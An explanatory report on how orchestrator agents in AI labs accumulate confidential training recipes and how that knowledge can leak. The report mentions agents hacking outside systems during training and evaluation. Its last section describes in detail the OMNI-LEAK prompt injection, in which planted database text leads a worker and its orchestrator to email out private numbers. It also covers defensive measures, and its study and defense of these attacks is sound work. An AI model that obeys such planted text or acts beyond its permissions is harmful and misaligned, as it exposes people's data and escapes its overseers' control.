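# Orchestrator Agents and the Complete Recipe: Limiting What Any One AI Instance Knows in Automated Research

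## Why the agent that plans the research ends up knowing the recipe

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a search engine or a code runner and choosing each step based on earlier results. Companies that build advanced AI systems now give such agents a large part of their own research. When a job is too big for one agent, developers often arrange several in a hierarchy, where one agent splits up the work, others do the pieces, and the first merges the results. This can weaken secrecy, because the first agent can end up with a complete account of how the company builds its best model, even if every agent below it saw only a fragment.

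### Instances, contexts and orchestrators

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. A running copy of the model is an *instance*, and a company can run thousands of instances from the same weights at once. Each instance has its own *context*, the text it can currently read, which includes its instructions, messages, the files it has opened and its own earlier output. An instance that never opened a file cannot repeat its contents, even if another instance of the same model has the whole file in its context. Saying that an agent "knows" something about a project usually means that the information is in its context.

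A model's context has a limited length, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's answers can get worse as the context fills up. This is one reason to use several agents. Anthropic's developer guide *Building multi-agent systems* focuses on one hierarchical pattern, in which a lead agent, the *orchestrator*, splits a task into parts, starts a *worker* (the guide says "subagent") for each part, and merges the results. In the guide's sample research program, the orchestrator breaks a question into facets, each worker investigates one facet in its own context, and the orchestrator writes a synthesis. The orchestrator reads every worker's report, but the workers don't read one another's findings.

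The guide's reasons for this design are all about performance, so any effect on confidentiality is a by-product. It warns that several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task.

### What a training recipe contains

A *recipe* is the full set of choices that lets someone reproduce a result, here a trained model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives a simplified account of how a laboratory makes a model. It builds a large computer, uses it to train a model to predict text from a very large dataset (pretraining), and then applies further techniques to bring out particular abilities. The main technique in that later stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*,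 says reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant.

Suppose a recipe has 12 parts in four groups of three. The first three groups mostly govern pretraining, and the fourth covers everything after it.

| Group | The three parts |
|---|---|
| Data | the mix of sources; the filter that removes poor text; the method for generating artificial text |
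| Architecture | the design of a layer; the number of layers; the way the model relates distant words to each other |
| Training settings | the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights); the batch size (how much text goes into each step); the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights |
| Post-training | the example conversations; the tasks for reinforcement learning; the method for scoring answers |

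The list is a made-up example for counting, and a real recipe has many more choices. The list also leaves out the large computer that Pachocki's account begins with. Someone who steals a recipe still needs chips to use it, so rival laboratories and states that already have them have the most to gain.

### Why laboratories guard it

A model's weights sit in one large file that a security team can lock away and monitor for movement, but a recipe has no single location. In the RAND study *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues use the term *algorithmic insights* for the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They note that some of these can be passed on in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner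 draws a comparison with trading firms, where people told him that an hour's talk with a competitor would be enough to wipe out their firm's advantage.

A recipe also stays useful for longer than the model it produced. Someone who steals a model's weights gets that one model as it was on the day of the theft, while someone with the recipe can also train the next model, using more chips and making changes. Some parts of the recipe will go out of date sooner than others, since a batch size that suits one model may be wrong for a larger one, while a good text filter will probably stay good.

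Aschenbrenner estimated the value of better training methods by assuming that their efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. A laboratory two years ahead would then have methods equivalent to a tenfold larger computer (10^(0.5 × 2) = 10), and one four years ahead would have a hundredfold advantage. The estimate comes from an advocate, and it assumes leads of several years, which a competitor could shorten by finding the same techniques independently. In 2024 he thought stolen weights were of little use without the recipe, but he expected them to become very valuable once models could do AI research themselves.

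Recent conduct is better evidence that laboratories care. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examine internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He called the material commercially sensitive and feared handing out "a roadmap for others to go faster", but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder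 for others to check.

McCandlish's two reasons both favor secrecy, so an outsider cannot tell how much of it is caution and how much is business. The redacted evidence also concerned the causes of a speedup, which is broader than one model's recipe. Still, laboratories are also guarded about much less revealing facts. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had to think before publishing a single curve of its models' prediction error over time, because the curve shows competitors more clearly where the company stands. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by sharing Anthropic's curve and remarked that laboratories rarely share such data.

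### Held share and reachable share

Two fractions describe how much of a recipe one instance has. Its *held share* is the fraction of the recipe's parts that are in its context. Its *reachable share* also counts the parts it could read through the files, tools and messages open to it, so the reachable share is at least as large as the held share and often much larger.

A single agent that does the whole project tries out data mixes, layer designs, learning rates and scoring methods. By the end, its context contains the winning choice in each case, so its held share is 12 of 12. On a long project, early results may drop out of its limited context, but if the agent kept notes in a file, it can reread them, and its reachable share is still 12 of 12.

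An orchestrator could split the same project among four workers, one for each group. Each worker would study only its own group and so know 3 of the 12 parts, or 25%. But if the workers' reports include the settings, the orchestrator reads all 12 parts and knows as much as the single agent did.

Workers need not report every setting, and a good orchestrator does not read everything its workers read. The Anthropic guide gives the example of a customer-support agent that needs the status of an order. A worker reads an order history of more than 2,000 tokens and passes on the 50 to 100 that matter, which cuts the orchestrator's reading by a factor of at least 20. Summarizing this way does little to hide a recipe. "Use a batch of this size with that learning rate" takes a dozen or so tokens, and it is exactly what a worker on training settings went to find out. In this kind of research, the useful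 part of a long experiment is also the secret part, so a summary that keeps the useful part will tend to reveal the secret.

The orchestrator also needs details to do its job. It has to tell each worker what to try, and a sensible assignment for the architecture worker may have to name the test data. It also has to notice when two good results do not work together. For example, the best learning rate depends on the model's design, so some agent must look at both. Anthropic's guide advises developers to split work only where the contexts can be truly separate, and to leave tightly coupled components with one agent, because information degrades at each handoff. A laboratory that followed this advice might give architecture and training settings to the same worker. That worker would then hold 6 of the 12 parts, and only three workers would cover the four groups.

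Suppose a laboratory still limits each report to one setting out of three. The orchestrator's held share falls to 4 of 12, but its reachable share stays the same as long as it can ask a worker for the other two settings or give it the new task of listing them. File access matters as much for the workers. A worker can reach only its own three parts if each worker has a private folder. But if they all save their results in one shared folder, which is the convenient way to set up a project, every worker can reach the entire recipe while holding a quarter of it.

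| Instance | Held share | Reachable share, private folders | Reachable share, one shared folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent doing everything | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Each of four workers | 3 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Orchestrator, reports carry all settings | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Orchestrator, reports carry one setting each | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Both fractions treat every part of the recipe as equally valuable, but in real recipes some parts matter more than others. Eleven of the twelve choices might be standard practice at any competent laboratory, while the twelfth might be the discovery that gives the company its lead. A worker that holds three parts, including the discovery, would then be more valuable to a thief than an orchestrator that holds the other nine. The fractions roughly indicate whether someone could reproduce the whole result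 from one instance, but they are a poor measure of how valuable any single leak would be.

### Four ways out

A recipe in an agent's context does no harm by being there. It has to get out, and one instance offers four routes.

An outsider can plant instructions in the web pages, documents and messages that agents read, and a language model cannot reliably separate text it should obey from text it should only read. This technique, called *prompt injection*, may get the agent to send out whatever it can find. The size of the loss depends on how much of the recipe the agent can reach, since the planted command can tell it to open files first. The attacker does not need direct access to the orchestrator, since experimenters have already reached one through a single worker.

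Someone can also steal the records, since companies store their agents' transcripts and the agents save notes. An intruder who copies an orchestrator's log doesn't need to access the model or trick it. The log may well contain more than the context did at any given moment, because it keeps the parts that later dropped out. Shutting down an instance empties its context but doesn't delete the stored log.

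People also read transcripts as part of their job. A researcher who supervises an orchestrator sees what it sees, and so does a safety reviewer. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives Anthropic's own figures: an automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer automated look, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to humans. These reviewers read few transcripts, and they do so to catch dangerous behaviour, but one who reads an orchestrator's transcript from beginning to end may learn in an afternoon what the company has deliberately divided among several teams, and can remember it after leaving. Cutting back on review would close this route but weaken oversight of the agents, which would be a mistake if they may misbehave.

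The remaining route is that the instance sends the material out, or uses it, without being told to. Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Our latest work*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists a November 2026 report on agents that attempted exploits against the institute's website while a third party was running an alignment evaluation. Both cases involved agents acting against outside systems, not giving away their developers' methods, but they make it harder to assume that an instance with a complete recipe and a network connection will use the connection only as intended.

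Dividing a recipe among instances helps against all four routes only by limiting how much of it can be lost from any one context. It doesn't reduce the abilities of any instance, since they may all share the same weights. In the sample code of Anthropic's guide, for example, the orchestrator and every worker call the same Claude model. A worker with three of the twelve parts is then as skilled as the orchestrator with all twelve, and could do just as much with the recipe if it got the other nine. The protection fails entirely if the company trains the weights on the project's own records.

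The same skill might let a worker work out the missing parts unaided. It often could for the ordinary parts, since much about how to train a language model is public. For the valuable parts, it probably can't yet. McCandlish, in his statement on the METR assessment, reports METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He adds that METR thinks development could accelerate further by default, so a laboratory would be unwise to rely on that limit to protect its secrets.

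### How much research the agents already do

This concern is current because AI agents already do more than minor jobs in the laboratories. Mint reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February, according to figures the company published in September 2026. AI at least collaborates with people on more than 90% of the work. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

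"Leads" has a narrower meaning than the word suggests. The figures use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. Raj defines AL3 and AL4 in *AI is now building AI*. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls leading, a person gives a general instruction and keeps watch while the AI does most of the job from start to finish. Anthropic put none of the work it measured at AL5. For the secrecy of a recipe, though, AL4 is already a high level. An agent that gets a brief prompt and carries a training experiment most of the way to a result has to find out the details for itself, and its supervisor can take part without being the one who combines them.

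Anthropic built the index behind the 26% as a prototype from its own internal records, including Slack messages, and the company has an interest in how the result looks. The count of agents covers one platform, so the total may be higher, but many agents may be idle at any moment. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic finding that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. That share probably does not apply to agents that run without a person at the keyboard, so multiplying it by 30,000 would be a mistake. The same study found that agents' working hours at the company overtook human working hours in March 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its numbers to shift if developers agreed to coordinate the pace of their work.

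A count of running agents also doesn't show how many are orchestrators, or how much of a recipe any one of them holds. An agent that fixes a web page for the sales team counts the same as one that merges the results of forty training experiments. Engineering work can also bring an agent near the recipe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the building of a frontier model into engineering and research, and counts overseeing the training as engineering. An agent that starts or monitors a training run normally needs to open the run's configuration file, which lists many of the recipe's choices in one place. Such an agent could have a large reachable share without having planned any experiments.

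## Anthropic's Research feature: one lead agent and its workers

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has an orchestrator feature called Research that answers open-ended questions by searching the web, a user's Google Workspace and other connected services. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes its engineering in unusual detail, including what passes between the agents. Research collects facts that other people have written down and does not develop training methods, so applying it to recipes is an analogy. But if a laboratory gave the same hierarchy a training question, information would flow the same way, with training settings in place of facts.

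### One query, step by step

A user's query goes to a lead agent, which is the orchestrator in this system. The lead plans an approach, judges the query's difficulty and decides how many workers to start. It then saves its plan to a separate store, which Anthropic calls Memory, because the system truncates the lead's context once it exceeds 200,000 tokens.

Next the lead writes a brief for each worker, with an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and the limits of the task. Anthropic tells the lead how much effort to use: one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four workers for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. In a post titled *Anthropic*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the published instructions, in which Anthropic tells the lead to leave extensive tool calls to the workers and typically to run three workers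 at once. The lead therefore gets most of its information from the workers' reports.

Each worker searches in its own context, judges what it finds, adjusts its next query and returns the results. The lead waits for the whole batch to finish and cannot redirect a worker in the meantime. The workers cannot coordinate with each other, so one worker's discovery can reach another only through the lead, in the next round of briefs. The lead merges the findings and, if it needs more, revises its strategy or starts further workers. Once the lead has enough, the system passes all the findings to a separate citation agent, which goes through the source documents and the report to find where the citations belong. The user then receives the finished report.

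| Stage | Lead agent | One worker | Memory store | Citation agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | the query and the plan | not yet running | the plan | not yet running |
| Briefing | the plan and every brief | its own brief | the plan | not yet running |
| Searching | the plan and every brief | its brief and the pages it has read | the plan | not yet running |
| Merging | every worker's findings | its own material | the plan and, on long jobs, summaries of finished phases | not yet running |
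| Citing | every worker's findings and the report | its own material | the same as before | every worker's findings, the source documents and the report |

By the end, the combined findings are in at least three places: the lead's context, the citation agent's context and the report. On a long job, the memory store comes close to being a fourth, because Anthropic has its long-running agents summarize each finished phase and save the essentials outside their context. Anthropic also saves regular checkpoints so that an agent can resume after an error. For the lead to resume, its checkpoint has to contain, or point to, what it had learned.

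The citation agent needs all the findings to do its job, but a security review could easily overlook it because the work looks clerical and involves no decisions about the research. In a laboratory, an agent that writes up results or checks a report's numbers against the experiment logs would be in the same position. The saved plan also deserves more protection than it might get. A plan for improving a training recipe names the choices the laboratory thinks are still worth testing, which would interest a competitor even if the file contained no results.

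Truncation can lower the lead's held share, but the lead can still retrieve what it saved. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in a system that turns mathematics into a form a computer can check. When the orchestrator's conversation nears its limit, the system replaces older exchanges with a summary and restores the orchestrator's list of running workers and remaining tasks. The orchestrator can still retrieve the results of finished workers, and an archive keeps durable knowledge.

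The context limit has also grown. The blog mejba.me lists a context window of one million tokens for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, five times the length at which the 2025 system truncated its context. A lead agent running on one of these models can keep more of its workers' findings in context for longer.

### Why the lead has to know so much

The lead reads short reports instead of sources, but it needs to know a good deal before any report arrives.

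Anthropic at first let the lead give short instructions, such as "research the semiconductor shortage." One worker looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Without detailed task descriptions, workers repeated one another's searches, left gaps or missed information they needed. To write such a description, the lead has to know what the project has already settled, what every other worker is doing and what would count as an answer.

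*AOrchestra* (2026) tested how much of this knowledge a lead should pass down. Its orchestrator selected the relevant parts of its history for each worker. The experimenters compared this with giving workers only their instructions and with giving them the orchestrator's full context. On 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, workers given the selected history scored highest. Workers with only instructions lacked clues from earlier steps, and workers with the full context had to cope with a lot of irrelevant material.

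The sample is small, but if the result holds up, a company can limit what its workers know without making them worse at their jobs, and may even make them better. This only partly helps secrecy, because the orchestrator has to select what each worker sees, and it can select well only if it has seen the whole. The selected material also comes from other workers, which widens what each worker knows. In the twelve-part example, the orchestrator might tell the architecture worker which learning rate and batch size the training-settings worker had chosen, and the architecture worker would then know 5 of the 12 parts instead of 3.

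Anthropic suggests that workers save bulky output, such as code or a long report, in outside storage and pass the lead only a reference to it. It recommends this to avoid the overhead of copying the output and the loss of detail in retelling it. If the files contained recipe details, the lead could still open them unless the company blocked its access, which Anthropic does not discuss.

### What the design gained in 2025, and since

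A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, as the workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research evaluation. Anthropic gives the relative gain without the underlying scores. If the scores were percentages, the gain could be from 20% to 38%, or from 50% to 95%. Anthropic says the advantage was largest for questions with many independent branches. For example, when asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team found them by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched slowly in sequence and failed.

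The team also used far more computing. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly 4 times as many as one agent. In Anthropic's analysis of performance on BrowseComp, a benchmark on which agents look for information that is hard to find online, token use alone explained 80% of the variance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, which the extra contexts make possible. Anthropic similarly says that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

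Later results on BrowseComp show a much smaller gap. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model in February 2026, reports scores of 83.73% for the best single agent and 86.57% for a multi-agent team. Anthropic had corrected both figures after finding that some runs had reached answers in unintended ways. It reran the team's suspect problems but marked the single agent's as wrong, which slightly favors the team. The internal evaluation of 2025 was a different test, so these results do not establish that the advantage shrank from 90% to 3%. Still, a team has little room to improve on a single agent that answers five in six questions correctly. Anthropic has kept testing teams, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a separate section on them.

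Stronger single agents have mixed effects on secrecy. A company that no longer needs a team of agents for performance may go back to using one agent per project, and that agent would hold all 12 parts.

### When a worker's transcript reaches the orchestrator

The Research design relies on workers sending up short findings and keeping the rest. Ordinary tools can send up much more, even without an attacker. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Rahul Garg (2026), an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, describes a session with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which four workers were revising part of a codebase. The orchestrator suggested checking on them, and he agreed. The tool it used fetched one worker's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and tool output, and placed it in the orchestrator's context. A second status check did the same thing. The text remained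 in the context for every later turn.

When Garg asked the orchestrator to review its own session, it claimed that these checks had used more tokens than all the work the four agents duplicated, but he had no token counts to confirm this. He does vouch that the transcripts arrived. This is one engineer's account of one session, so it shows that the boundary can fail in this way but not how often.

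If a recipe's 12 settings were split evenly among four workers and each worker reported one, the orchestrator would hold 4 of the 12. Fetching one worker's transcript would add that worker's other two settings, for a total of 6, and fetching a second worker's would bring it to 8. The transcripts would also include failed experiments, which summaries normally leave out and which a competitor could then avoid repeating.

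Garg responded by adding rules to the instructions that every session loads. Under these rules, the orchestrator should not check on workers when it can answer from information it already has, or fetch a full transcript for a lightweight question. The rules may well reduce accidents, but the tool can still fetch the transcript if the orchestrator breaks them or follows text planted by an attacker.

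*Dynamic Attentional Context Scoping* (2026) enforces this restraint in software. The orchestrator normally holds only a status entry of at most 200 tokens per agent, or 2,000 tokens for ten agents. To steer one agent, it opens a focus session, which loads that agent's task, its earlier exchanges with the orchestrator and a summary of its current output. Until the session ends, the orchestrator sees only compressed entries for the other agents. This limits the share of information it holds at any moment, but it can still open a session with each agent in turn. The design is meant to keep the orchestrator's attention focused, not to keep information secret from it.

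Other developers deliberately send the full record to the parent agent. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), where agents try to prove that software meets its specification, the parent agent works from each worker's complete transcript, including every tool call, and a short debrief. The parent can start a new worker or resume an old one from exactly where it stopped. In *MadAgents* (2026), the orchestrator, the planner and the reviewer share one conversation history, so three agents, rather than one, have the combined information.

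### The argument for sharing everything

The day before Anthropic published its account, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that most developers should not build such systems. Yan (2025) imagines an orchestrator building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. It asks one worker for a moving background with green pipes and another for a bird that the player can move up and down. The background looks like Super Mario Bros., the bird moves wrongly, and the final agent has to combine two mismatched pieces.

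Yan argued that every action carries unwritten decisions, about style for instance, and that agents who cannot see one another's decisions will make conflicting ones. He concluded that agents should share their full traces and not just messages. His default was a single agent working in one continuous context, with a second model to compress the history if the job ran long. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (jxnl.co, 2025), an interview from that September, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone, in which critical information gets lost along the way.

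His argument applies well to training research, where a learning rate has to suit the layer design just as the bird has to suit the background. If Yan is right, an agent that sees every choice behind a recipe is best able to find a good one, and any limit on what that agent sees lowers the recipe's quality.

Ten months later, he had partly changed his mind. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now runs teams in which one agent does all the writing and the others advise or criticize. The company's review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposes, and Cognition rates about 58% of those bugs as severe. The reviewer works best when it shares no context with the agent that wrote the code. It starts from the changes alone and looks up whatever else it needs. Yan attributes this to the shorter context, which leaves the model less to attend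 to, and to the reviewer's need to question choices the writer took for granted.

These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, but they are the best evidence in this dispute that an agent can do better work by starting with less information. A laboratory could probably have a fresh instance check a training run without telling it how the rest of the recipe was developed. But that instance can still read the codebase, so it may be able to reach a large share of the recipe.

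Elsewhere Cognition shares more context. When its working agent consults a stronger model, Yan recommends giving that model a copy of the agent's full context, which creates another instance that holds everything. For large jobs, a manager agent splits the work, starts other agents and merges their results. Cognition found that managers tended to give overly prescriptive instructions, which backfired when the managers did not know the codebase well. Yan dismisses unstructured swarms, where many agents negotiate with none in charge, as "mostly a distraction." Although he started from the opposite position to Anthropic's, he still ended up with a central manager that has to be well informed.

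### What removing the center costs

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) at Google and MIT ran 260 configurations across six benchmarks with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They kept the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work alone and an aggregator joins their answers end to end without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator directs the others and checks their work. In a decentralized team, every agent exchanges messages with every other over several rounds of debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but workers can also send some messages directly to each other.

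The table gives the change in performance relative to a single agent on five of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | −14.9% | −5.4% | −3.1% |
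| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

Removing the orchestrator while letting the agents talk to one another did not hurt performance on average. Decentralized teams succeeded on 47.7% of tasks, centralized teams on 46.3% and single agents on 46.6%. Decentralized teams took roughly 26 turns, centralized teams roughly 28 and single agents 7. So performance alone is not a strong reason to use an orchestrator, although Cursor, which makes a code editor, had trouble when it let large numbers of coding agents coordinate as equals.

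The decentralized design is worse for secrecy because every agent in a debate reads everyone's findings, instead of a single orchestrator. If the four workers in the twelve-part example debated their settings, each would end up with all 12 parts, and an intruder could find them all in any of four contexts instead of only one.

Independent teams avoid this. Each worker would stay at 3 of 12, and because the aggregator only joins the answers, no model would have to read them all. But their success rate fell to 37.0%. Much of the trouble seems to be forgotten context. Kim and colleagues found that independent agents failed to use facts the team had already established in 24.1% of cases, against 8.3% with an orchestrator. They also estimate that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams, 7.8 times in decentralized ones and 4.4 times in centralized ones. I would not rely on those multiples,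 which come from an analysis of the agents' token records.

The factor was only about 1.1 to 1.3 when counted by failed tasks instead, and the error multiples did not predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for their other measures.

How much a team loses without an orchestrator depends on whether the parts of the job affect one another. Independent agents kept most of the gain in financial analysis, where one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they did slightly better than a single agent (+1.7%) while centralized teams did much worse (−19.2%), though each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse than the single agent.

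Research on a recipe includes both kinds of work. Forty trials of a text filter can run separately, and a simple program can rank their scores. Choosing a learning rate for a new layer design is closer to the Minecraft case, where one agent that saw everything performed best in these tests. A laboratory could do without an orchestrator for some of its experiments with little loss, but probably not for those where the choices interact.

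These results are a limited guide to laboratory research. The strongest models in the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025, and the tasks were short, averaging 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. None of the benchmarks resembles weeks of training experiments. Results also varied so much between tasks that the average change from using a team, −0.3%, is of little use for predicting how a team would do on any particular job.

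A laboratory that keeps a central orchestrator could use a weaker model for it, which could do less with a recipe if it misbehaved. On BrowseComp-Plus, Kim and colleagues found that strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, whereas Anthropic chose Opus to lead Sonnet. In a further test, though, centralized teams of mixed models trailed teams made up entirely of strong models by an average of 12.6 percentage points. A thief who copied the weak orchestrator's context would also get the same text as from a strong one.

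## OMNI-LEAK: reaching the orchestrator through one worker

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues at the University of Oxford and Toyota Motor Europe (2026) used prompt injection to reach an orchestrator through one of its workers. They attacked a small office system of the kind businesses use to query their records. Their target was employees' Social Security numbers, so the results apply to research secrets only by analogy.

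### The system and its safeguard

The system has three agents. A database agent turns plain-English questions into database queries and reports the answers. A notification agent writes and sends emails. The orchestrator talks to the user and calls the other two agents.

The database has a public table, with facts such as each employee's department, and a private table with the Social Security numbers. An access control lets the database agent read the private table only when the person using the system has permission. Otherwise, the agent cannot even learn that the table exists. Someone without permission therefore cannot get the numbers by asking the orchestrator, however they word the request.

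The design also isolates the workers, so neither knows that the other exists and only the orchestrator has a complete view of the system. Naik and colleagues point out that this should limit what an attacker can do with one hijacked worker, because that worker doesn't know enough to involve the rest. A laboratory that gave each part of a recipe to a separate worker would be relying on the same protection.

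### How one planted text gets the data out

The attacker puts text into a field of the public table. The paper doesn't specify how, but a junior employee might be allowed to add records, or a company's software might automatically file customer complaints in a database. The attacker then waits for someone with permission to use the system.

That person asks an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. While looking for the answer, the database agent reads the planted text and takes it as an instruction. Since the user has permission, the access control lets the agent read the private table. The agent returns the numbers to the orchestrator along with a request to send them to an outside address. The orchestrator passes the request on, and the notification agent sends the email.

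The database agent doesn't need to know that a notification agent exists. The planted text states the goal, and the orchestrator, which knows about every worker, works out how to achieve it. The access control works as designed throughout, but it checks who is using the system, not whose instructions the agent is following.

### What the experiment found

Naik and colleagues tested five models from 2025 with ten attacks. Each attack came in two versions, one written with knowledge of how the database was organized and one without. They ran every version on databases with 5, 20 and 100 rows per table, using five ordinary questions, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a theft only if the exact numbers reached the exact address, so a leak to the wrong address counted as a failed attack.

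The table gives the average number of runs per successful theft, so a lower number means a more vulnerable system. Each entry is based on 500 runs.

| Model (used for all three agents) | Attacker knows the database's layout: small / medium / large | Attacker does not know it: small / medium / large |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 / 4 / 6 | 7 / 7 / 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17 / 17 / 9 | 18 / 20 / 14 |
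| GPT-4.1 | 23 / 17 / 18 | 42 / 34 / 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 / none / none | none / none / none |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | none / none / none | none / none / none |

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack and often identified the planted text as suspicious. The paper counts o4-mini among the four vulnerable models, but attacks on it succeeded only once in 3,000 runs. A few figures differ between the paper's tables (one gives 13 instead of 9 for GPT-4.1 mini on the large database), but the differences don't change which models leaked.

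The right-hand column matters more for a laboratory, since an outsider would rarely know how the laboratory names its files. Without that knowledge, attackers stole data from GPT-4.1 a third to half as often, while Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked almost as often as before.

Database size had no consistent effect on the number of thefts, but it did affect how much the planted text disrupted ordinary work. When attackers did not know the layout, o4-mini answered 90.4% of the users' questions correctly on the small database and 76.4% on the large one, so staff might notice an attack on a large system sooner.

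Naik and colleagues warn that even a rate of one theft in 500 could expose a 100-person company within five days. This assumes that everyone asks a question a day, every question leads the agent to the planted text, and everyone has permission to see the private table. The theft rates in the table cover only questions that expose the agent to the planted text, and an attacker could wait a long time for one.

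### Extra agents and mixed models

Adding a third and fourth worker, one to prepare reports and one to schedule meetings, had little effect. With GPT-4.1 and an attacker who knew the layout, thefts from the large database fell from one in 18 runs to one in 72, but the rate for the medium database barely changed. The new workers had no part in the attack and reported to the same orchestrator, so the test does not show whether extra levels of management would help.

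Mixing models had a clearer effect. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini as the workers, the attackers succeeded once in every 6 to 16 runs, almost as often as against GPT-4.1 mini alone. The weaker database agent paraphrased the planted instruction, so the orchestrator received a harmless-looking request with no sign of where it came from. With the roles reversed, the attackers succeeded only a few times.

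A laboratory may want its workers to summarize so that the orchestrator reads less of the recipe, but a summary can also remove evidence that someone has tampered with the worker. The result is also a reason to use strong models for workers that read outside material. The test covered only one pair of models, so the size of the effect may differ for others.

### Who can see enough to notice

How developers connect agents determines how much of the job each one can see. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared several layouts. In the star, a centralized layout, each worker gets isolated instructions. In the mesh, which is decentralized, every agent sees the whole task. In a chain, each agent receives the previous agent's output. A star or mesh could also have a shared memory, which let every agent read the complete history of actions,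 observations and reasoning.

An agent that sees less of a task has less information for recognizing misuse. In browser tasks with GPT-4o, the star carried out 31% of harmful requests and the mesh 7%, compared with 10% for a single agent. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the mesh agents could recognize the harmful goal, while a worker in the star saw only a harmless-looking step. The ranking changed in code generation, where the chain did worst, at 42.5%, and the star did slightly better than the mesh. The attackers in this study were malicious users, not people planting text, so the percentages don't predict how often an attack like OMNI-LEAK would succeed.

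In a laboratory that arranges its agents in a star, a worker on training settings would be unlikely to notice that an odd request for the learning rate was helping a thief, because it doesn't know why anyone would need the number.

### Defenses, and tests on newer models

In their February 2026 preprint, Naik and colleagues tested no defense beyond the access control. They recommend that companies check data as it enters the system, filter messages between agents as well as those to and from users, and have the system alert a person when something looks suspicious.

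*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) did test several such measures, on a six-agent system that analyzes financial documents. Eight of its fourteen kinds of attack targeted the orchestrator alone. Paul and Nandy combined four defenses: signatures on messages between agents, filters at each agent's boundary, limits on each agent's tools, and a monitor for unusual message patterns. Together these cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%, although the paper's results by category average closer to 3%. The models dated from 2024, and the attackers used a fixed set of texts. Paul and Nandy expect attackers who adapt to do better.

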